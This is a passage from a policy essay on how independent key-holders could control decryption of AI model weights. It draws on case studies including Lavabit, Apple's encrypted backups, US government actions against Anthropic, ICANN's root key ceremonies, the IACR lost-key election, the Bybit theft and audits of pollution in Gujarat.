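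- **16 July:** The court issued a warrant for the keys. Levison then let the FBI install its device, but much of what the device collected was unreadable without them.
- **2 August:** Under an order to surrender the keys by 5 p.m., he supplied an 11-page printout of largely illegible characters in 4-point type.
- **5 August:** The court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until he provided the keys.
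- **7 August:** He provided them. He also shut Lavabit down, believing, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *In Re*, that it could no longer claim to be a secure service.

Levison lost his appeal in April 2014 because he had not raised his main legal arguments in the lower court, where he had appeared at one hearing without a lawyer. The US government (2013) argued that the surveillance device needed the keys to work, and that the constitutional limits on searches did not prevent investigators from obtaining them. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the demand was unreasonable because it put every customer's communications at risk. The appeal judges did not decide between these arguments.

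On 13 July, Levison in effect offered to use the keys himself without handing them over. An independent key-holder for model weights could make a more credible offer by letting a court's experts watch each decryption and inspect the log. If it held a different key share for each model, an order about one model would not expose the others. It would also need lawyers ready to object at the first hearing. Even so, a court that rejected its arguments could order it to approve the decryption.

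Closing down would be a poor last resort for a key-holder. If the key-holder destroyed the only copy of its share, the developer could no longer decrypt its own model. If it surrendered the share first, as Levison did with his keys, closing down would not keep the share from the government.

### BitLocker and Apple's encrypted backups

Whether a company can comply often depends on where the keys are stored. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, creates a recovery key that many users store with Microsoft in case they lose access to their computer. Forbes reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam. Microsoft told Forbes that it received about 20 such requests a year and often could not help because the user had never stored the key with the company.

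Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for online backups, keeps the keys only on the user's devices. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected this way, and the Washington Post revealed the order the following month. Apple could not open the backups and said it would never build a back door. Instead, it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, so it held the keys to their backups and could open them in response to a warrant. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second order, this time limited to British users' data.

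Microsoft could not comply with government demands for the data of users who had kept their own keys, so those users were protected. Apple's experience suggests that this protection lasts only as long as the government tolerates it, since a government can order a company to make itself able to comply.

A key-holder with one share of a model's key is in a better position than Microsoft, because investigators who obtain that share can't decrypt anything with it alone. But if the developer is in the same country, the government only has to issue two orders instead of one. It could also order both parties to approve a new enclave program that copies the weights out, which would be equivalent to Britain's demand to Apple.

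### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The US military used versions of Anthropic's Claude under a policy that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

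Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

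Press reports differed on what that would involve. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software without the company's agreement, while Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described a threat to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs. To allow the use of an existing model, a key-holder would only have to approve routine requests. Tailoring the model would require more training, with work by Anthropic's engineers and a new program for the key-holder to review.

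Anthropic refused, and the government chose to exclude the company rather than compel it to comply. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The department had made its designations under two laws. In August the California judge ruled one designation unlawful, partly because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views. In September a federal appeal court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic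 a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one.

Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. If the department's servers had needed an outside key-holder's share of the key to decrypt the weights, the key-holder could have stopped the model from restarting by withholding that share. But the key-holder could not have told from a decryption request whether the server would use the model to translate documents or direct a weapon, so it would have had to allow both or neither.

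A key-holder would also have given the department a better argument for blacklisting Anthropic. The department first based its risk assessment on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the military was using them, but backed away from this because Anthropic had no such access. A key-holder that could prevent restarts would have had real power over a military system, and the department would probably have refused to buy a model on those terms.

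An independent key-holder might have withstood commercial pressure better. The designation threatened Anthropic because the company sells to the government and its contractors. A key-holder with secure funding and no such customers would have less to lose, though officials could still press the developer to dismiss the key-holder.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were released on 9 June and are the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Fable was for general use, and Mythos was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order on 12 June and was told to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United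 States and those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, which Bloomberg published four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal provisions:

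- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia and China.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The Harvard Law Review doubted that answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but agreed that weights fit export law better than remote access does. The government would therefore have a stronger legal position in restricting who can receive the weights than in restricting remote access.

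The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

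The government let Anthropic restore some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

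Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) quoted him as saying that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

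No key-holder could have kept Fable running, because decryption would have needed Anthropic's cooperation too. The government could have ordered a key-holder to refuse new requests, but this would have been slower than ordering Anthropic to act. In the earlier example, where each enclave restarts once a week, some servers would have kept running for days, whereas Anthropic disabled its models within hours.

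A key-holder might have been more useful before the government sent its letter. If it had been able to pause a model and both sides had trusted its judgement, it could have examined Amazon's report and decided whether the problem justified a pause. It would have needed people who could test the safeguards, and any foreign nationals among them would have lost access to the model once the order arrived.

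It would also have needed to distinguish between Fable and Mythos. Since both use the same underlying model, withholding one share of the key could have stopped both. The government restored Mythos first, and to allow that, the key-holder would have had to approve separate enclave programs for the two sets of safeguards.

### Holding keys abroad

A key-holder with no staff, property or parent company in the developer's country would be harder for that country's courts to punish. The penalty of $5,000 a day worked on Levison because he was within the court's reach. Moving only the servers overseas would achieve little, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that service providers under US jurisdiction control abroad.

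However, a government that could not compel the key-holder could still order the developer to keep a readable copy of its next model or to stop using a foreign key-holder. It might also invoke export law. The June order's definition of foreign nationals included organisations incorporated outside the United States, so a foreign key-holder could not have tested Fable without a licence. The key-holder's share reveals nothing about the weights, which is a good argument against treating the share as an export, but the US government might disagree.

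The key-holder's country would also gain a veto over the developer. Hegseth would not accept limits on military use from an American company, so the Pentagon would probably not accept a veto that a foreign court could control.

Customers outside the United States have the opposite worry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that the June order showed how allied users could lose an advanced model overnight. Microsoft had already promised its European customers to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a lawsuit may be too slow, and Anthropic chose to comply with the June order immediately.

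Dividing the key among several countries reduces the power of any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, a government makes a demand of three key-holders in different countries, and each has a 10% chance of complying, independently of the others. The table leaves out the developer.

| Key-holders | Government forces decryption | Government blocks decryption |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Three, and all must consent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
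| Three, and any two can consent | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Compared with having a single key-holder, requiring three key-holders to consent makes forced decryption very unlikely, but it nearly triples the chance that a government can stop the model, because the government needs to persuade only one of them to refuse. Requiring consent from any two of the three reduces both risks, but then no key-holder can block decryption alone. Some proposals would give the key shares to states instead of private organisations.

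The key-holders might not decide independently, because allied governments share intelligence and could agree to issue the same order. None of these arrangements would prevent a repeat of the June suspension, because the developer's own government could still order the developer to stop.

### Secret orders and public logs

Governments often keep their orders secret. The appeal in Levison's case was officially titled *In Re: Under Seal*, and he gave no specific reasons publicly when he closed Lavabit. British law generally forbids a company from revealing that it has received an order like Apple's. The Commerce Department sent its June letter privately, and users learned of it that day because Anthropic announced it.

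A secret order could make a key-holder approve requests it would otherwise refuse while others still believed it was independent. Some companies try to get around this secrecy by regularly publishing a statement that they have received no secret orders and stopping if they receive one. A court could decide that stopping reveals the order, and might tell the company to keep publishing the statement even though it is now false.

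A public log would be harder to falsify than a private one. The key-holder could record every request and include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that anyone with an older copy would notice if the key-holder changed a past entry. The approved enclave program could also decrypt the weights only after checking that its own request was in the log. If a government then forced the key-holder to approve a request, the public would see that a decryption had taken place, but not why.

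Logging protects much better against an order to use the key than against an order to hand it over. A government with both key shares could decrypt the weights on its own machines without leaving a log entry. It could also order the key-holder and developer to approve a program that skipped the check. The first sign of this in the log might be the new program's measurement, which outside experts could compare with the published source code.

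Governments can have good reasons for secrecy. If investigators suspected a developer of planning a crime with its own model, the developer could see a public log entry and destroy evidence. Entries that showed when and where a developer decrypted its most valuable models might also help thieves. The key-holder could reduce both risks by waiting 30 days to publish an entry, but this would also delay public warning of misuse. It could tell the other key-holders immediately, in the hope that at least one was free to object.

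### Legal protection and government override

A law could forbid officials from demanding a key-holder's share of the key, and let them order the key-holder to approve or refuse a request only on stated grounds. It could also prevent the developer from dismissing the key-holder for refusing a request. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process for using it. Rozenshtein likewise argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government intends to switch models on and off.

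Procedures in existing law did not slow the June order. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that export law requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They also asked what criteria would determine when the order ended and who would decide.

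Courts moved too slowly to help much in either dispute. Harvard Law Review mentions a lawsuit against the June order, filed on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. The California ruling for Anthropic came six months after Trump and Hegseth acted. In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to block the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case.

A law protecting a key-holder would work better if an order to decrypt had no effect until a judge approved it. Officials would then have to go to court before acting, and the key-holder could challenge an order without disobeying it. The legislature could still repeal the law, or give the government emergency powers that overrode it.

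There is also a serious case for letting an elected government overrule a private key-holder. Voters can remove a government but not a key-holder's directors. Officials may have secret intelligence that the key-holder lacks, and a refusal during a war or a major cyberattack could lead to deaths. Amodei accepted that the Defense Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the April decision in which the Washington court weighed possible financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

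This is a good reason not to give a private organisation a permanent veto over the state, but it doesn't justify letting one official override a key-holder alone. In June a single department used a private letter to cut off a model in use worldwide. In the Pentagon dispute, the California judge found that officials had punished a company for its opinions. An elected government also includes a legislature and, in a constitutional system, answers to courts.

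One possible compromise would let the government stop decryption immediately, but only for 14 days unless a judge extended the order. The government would need a judge's approval before forcing a decryption, because a mistake there would be harder to undo. A mistaken suspension could be expensive and disrupt many people's work, but the government could end it. If officials wrongly obtained readable weights, nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

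Officials would object that waiting even a few hours for a judge could take too long during a cyberattack. A judge on call could handle most emergencies, and the developer could keep defensive tools running in enclaves that already had the data key. A government willing to ignore its own courts could still use force against a key-holder within its borders. It would also need any key-holder abroad whose share was needed to decrypt the weights to cooperate, unless it had already made the developer keep an unencrypted copy.

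## The internet's root key and a lost election key: when key-holders are absent

A key-holder may be unable to act even when no government is pressuring it, because its staff are ill, its safe is jammed or someone has lost a key. In 2020 a jammed safe and then a pandemic kept people away from the root key that authenticates the top of the internet's naming system, but the key stayed in use. In 2025 a society of cryptographers lost the result of its election because one person had lost a key.

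### Who holds the root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists the organisations responsible for endings such as .org and .uk. Software can use digital signatures to check that nobody has altered the system's answers, and every chain of signatures starts from the root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, manages this key through its technical arm, IANA.

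IANA needs the root key only about four times a year. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone every day with a key of its own, and IANA uses the root key to sign Verisign's. It does this at a "key ceremony" in a secure facility in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), at least seven people in four roles have to cooperate:

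1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers each open one safe. One safe contains the hardware security modules that store the root key, and the other contains the cards that activate them.
3. Three of the site's seven cryptographic officers unlock their deposit boxes inside the second safe and take out their cards.

The officers are volunteers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 of them from 13 countries, seven for each site. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, IANA or Verisign can serve. Staff follow a published script, film every step and stream the ceremony online. The signing equipment is not connected to any network, so someone has to carry Verisign's request to it on a portable drive. A volunteer's account, APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), describes part of the job as watching the whole process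 and checking that staff follow the procedures.

IANA chose these combinations of people so that, if 5% of them were dishonest, the chance that a group could misuse the key would be less than one in a million. The officers alone would not achieve this, since the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.4%. The rest of the protection comes from the other roles, but ICANN's own staff fill several of those and answer to the same management, so the true risk may be higher.

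Seven more volunteers, the recovery share holders, protect against the loss of the key itself. IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and each holder has a share of the key that decrypts the backups. The holders keep their shares in tamper-evident bags in different parts of the world. Any five shares are enough to decrypt the backups, but the holders have no copy of the backups, so restoring the root key requires both IANA and at least five holders.

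The cryptographic officers have much less power than the recovery share holders. An officer takes home only the metal key to a deposit box, and the card inside the box stays in IANA's safe. If officers can't attend, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff reschedule, ask the officers to send their keys or, as a last resort, drill the boxes open while being filmed. The officers can therefore expose misuse of the root key, but they can't reliably prevent it.

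### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that one of the safes would not open. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced a postponement and mentioned the complete replica facility in Culpeper as a fallback, which IANA didn't need. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), a locksmith drilled for 20 hours while IANA's staff guarded the room in shifts. The ceremony went ahead about three days late, the first delay in ten years.

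The pandemic was harder to deal with, because the volunteers lived in many countries and could no longer travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options for the next ceremony, due in Culpeper on 23 April:

- Hold it as normal.
- Use only the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States, with no margin if one fell ill.
- Hold it in El Segundo with local staff and no volunteers present.
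- Stop signing the root zone and ask network operators around the world to turn off their checks.

ICANN expected the last option to cause widespread outages and perhaps destroy trust in the signatures. Doing nothing would have been no better, since checks would have started to fail in July.

IANA settled on a staff-only ceremony and asked for comments on a mailing list for network operators. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the volunteers' cards in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN acknowledged this risk and tried to limit it. Four volunteers sent their deposit box keys in tamper-evident bags to separate members of staff, so nobody had to drill the boxes. Seven people attended in person, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and the volunteers took part by video.

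This was a sensible response to an emergency, and ICANN carried it out in public with the volunteers' help. It also confirmed that IANA could use the root key with none of its outside key-holders in the room. Only 17 days before the ceremony, an internal ICANN committee had revised the rules to allow the plan. If an AI developer had similar powers over its key-holder, it could declare an emergency, rewrite the rules and decrypt the weights.

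### Signatures prepared in advance

The root zone survived both disruptions largely because IANA signs well ahead of time. Under an earlier edition of its rules, the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), each ceremony produces nine sets of signatures for the following quarter, one for every ten days or so. Each set is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next. The ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. The delayed February ceremony produced signatures for the quarter starting on 1 April, so IANA still had more than six weeks before they were needed.

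In April 2020 staff signed for three quarters instead of one. They did the same in February 2021, so two small meetings covered 18 months. IANA stored the later signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time, as Pavez (2021) reported in *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer* when sending the last set. During those months, IANA's staff could release the next set without asking the volunteers again, so the volunteers' absence did no harm.

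Advance signatures would also give IANA time to recover if it lost the root key completely. It would generate a new key within 48 hours and give network operators at least 30 days to install it while the existing signatures remained valid. IANA has replaced the root key twice under normal conditions, most recently on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN considered the change complete four days later, although some systems were affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* quotes an administrator who described undelivered email on servers running older software.

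IANA can replace a lost root key because the key only makes signatures. The root zone is public, so a new key can sign it again. But a new key can't decrypt a file encrypted with the old one.

### The cryptographers' lost election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) organises some of the main academic conferences on encryption. Its members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November 2025, according to Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). They used Helios, an online system that encrypts each vote. Three trustees from the election committee each held a private key, and the IACR needed all three keys to decrypt the result.

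One trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association calling this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The encrypted votes were intact, but the other two trustees could not decrypt them without the third key. There was no spare copy, and working out the missing key from public information would have meant breaking the encryption.

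The IACR had designed the system to stop two trustees from secretly decrypting votes, which seemed to the cryptographers a much greater risk than locking themselves out, according to heise's *WTF*. Because the old rule required all three trustees' keys, the votes stayed secret unless all three were dishonest, but one careless trustee could lose the result. The association started a new election at once and changed the threshold to two of three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Yung resigned as a trustee. Under the new threshold, the election can survive one lost key, but any two trustees can decrypt the votes.

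### Backing up a key-holder's share

The IACR could ask its members to vote again. If an independent key-holder lost its share of the key to a model, the developer would have to pay to train a new model and repeat its testing, because the new model would behave somewhat differently. A developer would be reckless to accept this risk without a backup.

But a backup that the developer controls defeats the arrangement, whether it is a copy of the key-holder's share or a readable copy of the weights. Sealing the backup in a tamper-evident bag would not help much, because by the time anyone noticed the broken seal, the developer could have decrypted the weights and made more copies.

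IANA's recovery shares are a better model. The key-holder could divide its share among seven custodians, any five of whom could restore it. The developer could not choose or dismiss the custodians. They would restore the share only inside a hardware module belonging to the key-holder or its successor, so the developer would never receive it. Gathering five custodians would be too slow for everyday decryption, but the delay matters less for a backup, which the key-holder would need only if its own equipment failed at every site.

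Backups also need testing, because custodians of a rarely used backup might not notice a missing piece for years. The IACR announced the loss of Yung's key only after voting had closed. IANA uses the root key every quarter, so it would discover a loss within about three months and still have unused signatures. Once a year, the key-holder could ask each custodian to decrypt a harmless test file it had encrypted for them, and issue new pieces if any custodian failed.

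### Naming a successor

If a key-holder goes bankrupt or stops working, spare shares preserve the key, but someone also has to take over its decisions. IANA currently lists 12 backup volunteers who can fill vacancies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records that it replaced two recovery share holders and issued new cards in April 2024. Turnover can still be slow even though IANA's rules limit the volunteers' terms. Three of the seven recovery share holders have served since 2010.

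IANA invites the volunteers who observe it. An AI developer should not choose its key-holder's successor in the same way, because it could use one unanswered request as an excuse to install a more obliging organisation. Letting the key-holder choose freely is also risky, because a key-holder that had lost its independence could pass its share to an organisation just as dependent on the developer. The parties could instead name two or three successors before training began and let the custodians decide when to transfer the share. The custodians would need evidence that the key-holder was unable to act, rather than slow or unpopular.

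### Approvals that expire

A key-holder could also copy IANA's practice of working ahead. The key-holder's staff could sign a policy that let its automatic service release the share to approved enclaves for 90 days, and renew the policy 33 days before it ran out. If all the staff then fell ill, the model could keep restarting normally for at least 33 days, as long as the service stayed online.

Longer approvals cover longer absences but weaken the key-holder's control. A nine-month approval, like the nine months of signatures in 2020, would be risky if the key-holder could not cancel it after discovering misuse. The service should accept a cancellation at any time, and the key-holder should store any approvals for later periods itself. The key-holder should also make cancelling easier than renewing, for example by requiring three members of staff to renew an approval but only one to suspend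 it for a few days.

### When no answer comes

Eventually an approval expires or a request goes unanswered, and the rules have to specify what happens then. By default, the weights stay unreadable unless someone supplies the missing share. Any other default requires a person or machine that can release the share without a new decision from the key-holder.

| Default if the key-holder doesn't answer | Whom it favours | How someone could exploit it |
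|---|---|---|
| Refuse | People who want to restrain the developer, and anyone who wants to stop the model | Attack the key-holder's staff or equipment |
| Approve | The developer | Flood the key-holder with requests, or hire away its reviewers |
| Continue existing uses but allow nothing new | The developer and its existing customers | Silence the key-holder before it can withdraw approval |
| Ask a substitute | Whoever appoints the substitute | Keep a strict key-holder from answering in order to reach a more lenient one |

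IANA's rules favour continuity, so if the officers can't attend in time, staff go ahead without them. This is reasonable for the root key, because almost everyone wants the root zone signed and the officers rarely have a reason to object. A key-holder for model weights is there partly to refuse consent, so a rule that treated its silence as consent would give the developer a reason to stop it from responding.

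For a model already in use, the best default is probably to let existing uses continue for a limited time, say 30 days. Customers would keep their service while the custodians looked for the key-holder's staff or transferred the share to a successor. The developer could not run new code or a new model during that period, and afterwards the default would become refusal. For a dangerous model that the developer had withheld from release, refusal should be the default from the start, since a delay would inconvenience a few researchers rather than millions of customers.

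The rules also have to distinguish silence from a refusal. If the key-holder signed an order to stop a model and later became absent, that absence should not restart the 30 days. A successor could reverse the order, but only after reviewing the reasons for it.

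## Bybit and the Gujarat pollution audits: when approvers are deceived or dependent

A key-holder could answer every request on time, free of government pressure, and still be useless because it approves requests it should refuse. In February 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer and unknowingly gave thieves control of about $1.5 billion. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. This gave the auditors a financial reason to overlook violations, and they often reported illegal levels of pollution as legal.

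### What Bybit's executives approved

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large amount of ether, a digital currency, in a "cold" wallet, which stays offline for safety. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to sign any transfer out of it. On 21 February, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a transfer between Bybit's own accounts. Zhou approved it from his home in Singapore. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him the money was gone.

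The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed the North Korean government. The hack was the largest cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when hackers took $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance, according to Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026).

The executives' screens showed the transfer they expected, with the correct address. But they signed a different request, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* notes that the attackers obtained three valid signatures, so the wallet's approval rule worked as designed.

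All three executives had relied on the same website, which belonged to Safe, a company whose software collects approvals for shared wallets. Investigators from the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's cloud storage, where the attackers had altered the website's code. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) quotes their interim report, which found the altered code on every machine used for the signing but no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The code interfered only with Bybit's wallet and one other, which probably belonged to the attackers, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the original code.

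The executives could still have discovered the deception on their hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key and can display what the owner is about to sign. The wallets received the attackers' version of the request, but Zhou later said he had not checked the details on his. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an investigator at Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, who said the signers approved the request without verifying the full details.

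Carelessness was only part of the problem. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and altered requests would look on a signer's device and found them easy to confuse, because the data that mattered was not human-readable. Bybit had also approved a similar legitimate request in January, so an executive who noticed the unusual format might still have accepted it.

### Several approvers, one display

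Requiring three signatures protects a company against one dishonest or careless executive, but it adds no protection against a false display that all three use. If an attacker has a 1% chance of falsifying that display, the risk is 1% whether three or thirty people use it to approve.

The hardware wallets could have provided a separate check. If each signer has a probability q of noticing a false request on the device, and one refusal is enough to stop it, the chance that somebody notices is

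P = 1 − (1 − q)³

With q at 20%, three signers would catch the false request about 49% of the time. If a clearer display raised q to 90%, they would catch it 99.9% of the time. With the unclear display, it would take 31 signers to do as well. These values of q are assumptions, but they suggest that showing each approver a readable request helps far more than adding approvers.

For model weights, the most important thing a key-holder approves is a new program for the enclaves. It formally approves the program's measurement, a hash that a human reader can't interpret. Suppose its staff read the source code on a website run by the developer and copied the measurement from the same page. The developer, or an intruder, could display harmless code next to the measurement of a program that copies the weights to a disk. Every reviewer who relied on the site would approve it, including those at other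 key-holders. The key-holder therefore needs to compile the code itself. If there are several key-holders, they should use different tools to do this, because the supplier of a shared tool, or someone who hacked the supplier, could deceive them all, as the hackers who compromised Safe deceived Bybit's signers.

Bybit's signers also believed they were approving a single payment when they were changing the wallet's rules. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends switching off the feature that made this possible. A key service for weights could similarly accept policy changes only through a separate channel with separate credentials. A request to restart an enclave could then never add a program to the approved list, whatever the reviewer's screen showed.

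The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests previewing the effect of each transaction before signing it. A preview helps only if it uses the real request and runs on a machine the attacker doesn't control. In October 2024, thieves used a similar deception to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business. CertiK reports that neither inspecting the request on screen nor simulating it revealed the problem. Trail of Bits, which partly inferred Bybit's practices from outside, advises checking each request on a separate secure workstation.

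Both organisations also recommend delaying large transfers. A delay would be a small burden for a key-holder whose staff made about 36 decisions a year, as in the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 enclaves. It would also be more valuable to a key-holder than to an exchange, because stolen money can sometimes be frozen or recovered, while a copied model cannot be frozen. Communications of the ACM reported that investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million of Bybit's losses. A delay helps only if someone uses it to examine the request by a different route.

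Rivas and colleagues suggest an automatic service that compares each transaction with preset rules. Such a service might have stopped the Bybit theft, since a computer can read the data that confused the executives. But automatic approval is also risky. Exchanges pay ordinary withdrawals from wallets that need no human approval, and the Binance thieves exploited one of these. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, writes that nobody stole Binance's keys. The exchange's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote, and most of the money left in about twenty minutes. A key-holder's automatic service should therefore stop and wait for a person when it receives an unusual number of requests, because an alert alone could come too late.

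### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Better displays help approvers who want to make the right decision, but they do little when an approver would lose income by refusing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much this kind of dependence matters in a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

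Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. The written rules appeared strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

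Plants nevertheless paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, when taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Because plants could choose a lenient auditor, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor more work.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the usual system and randomly selected 233 for a new one with four features:

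- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. They were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the same work.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

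Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the usual system. The clearest results were for particulates, fine particles in the plants' smoke. Auditors under the usual system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just below the limit:

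| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some remained, as the gap in the table's second row indicates.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too were less likely to report that a plant met the limits when someone other than the plant had assigned and paid them. Hiring more honest auditors therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed.

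About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they expected the regulator to act on truthful reports. It usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

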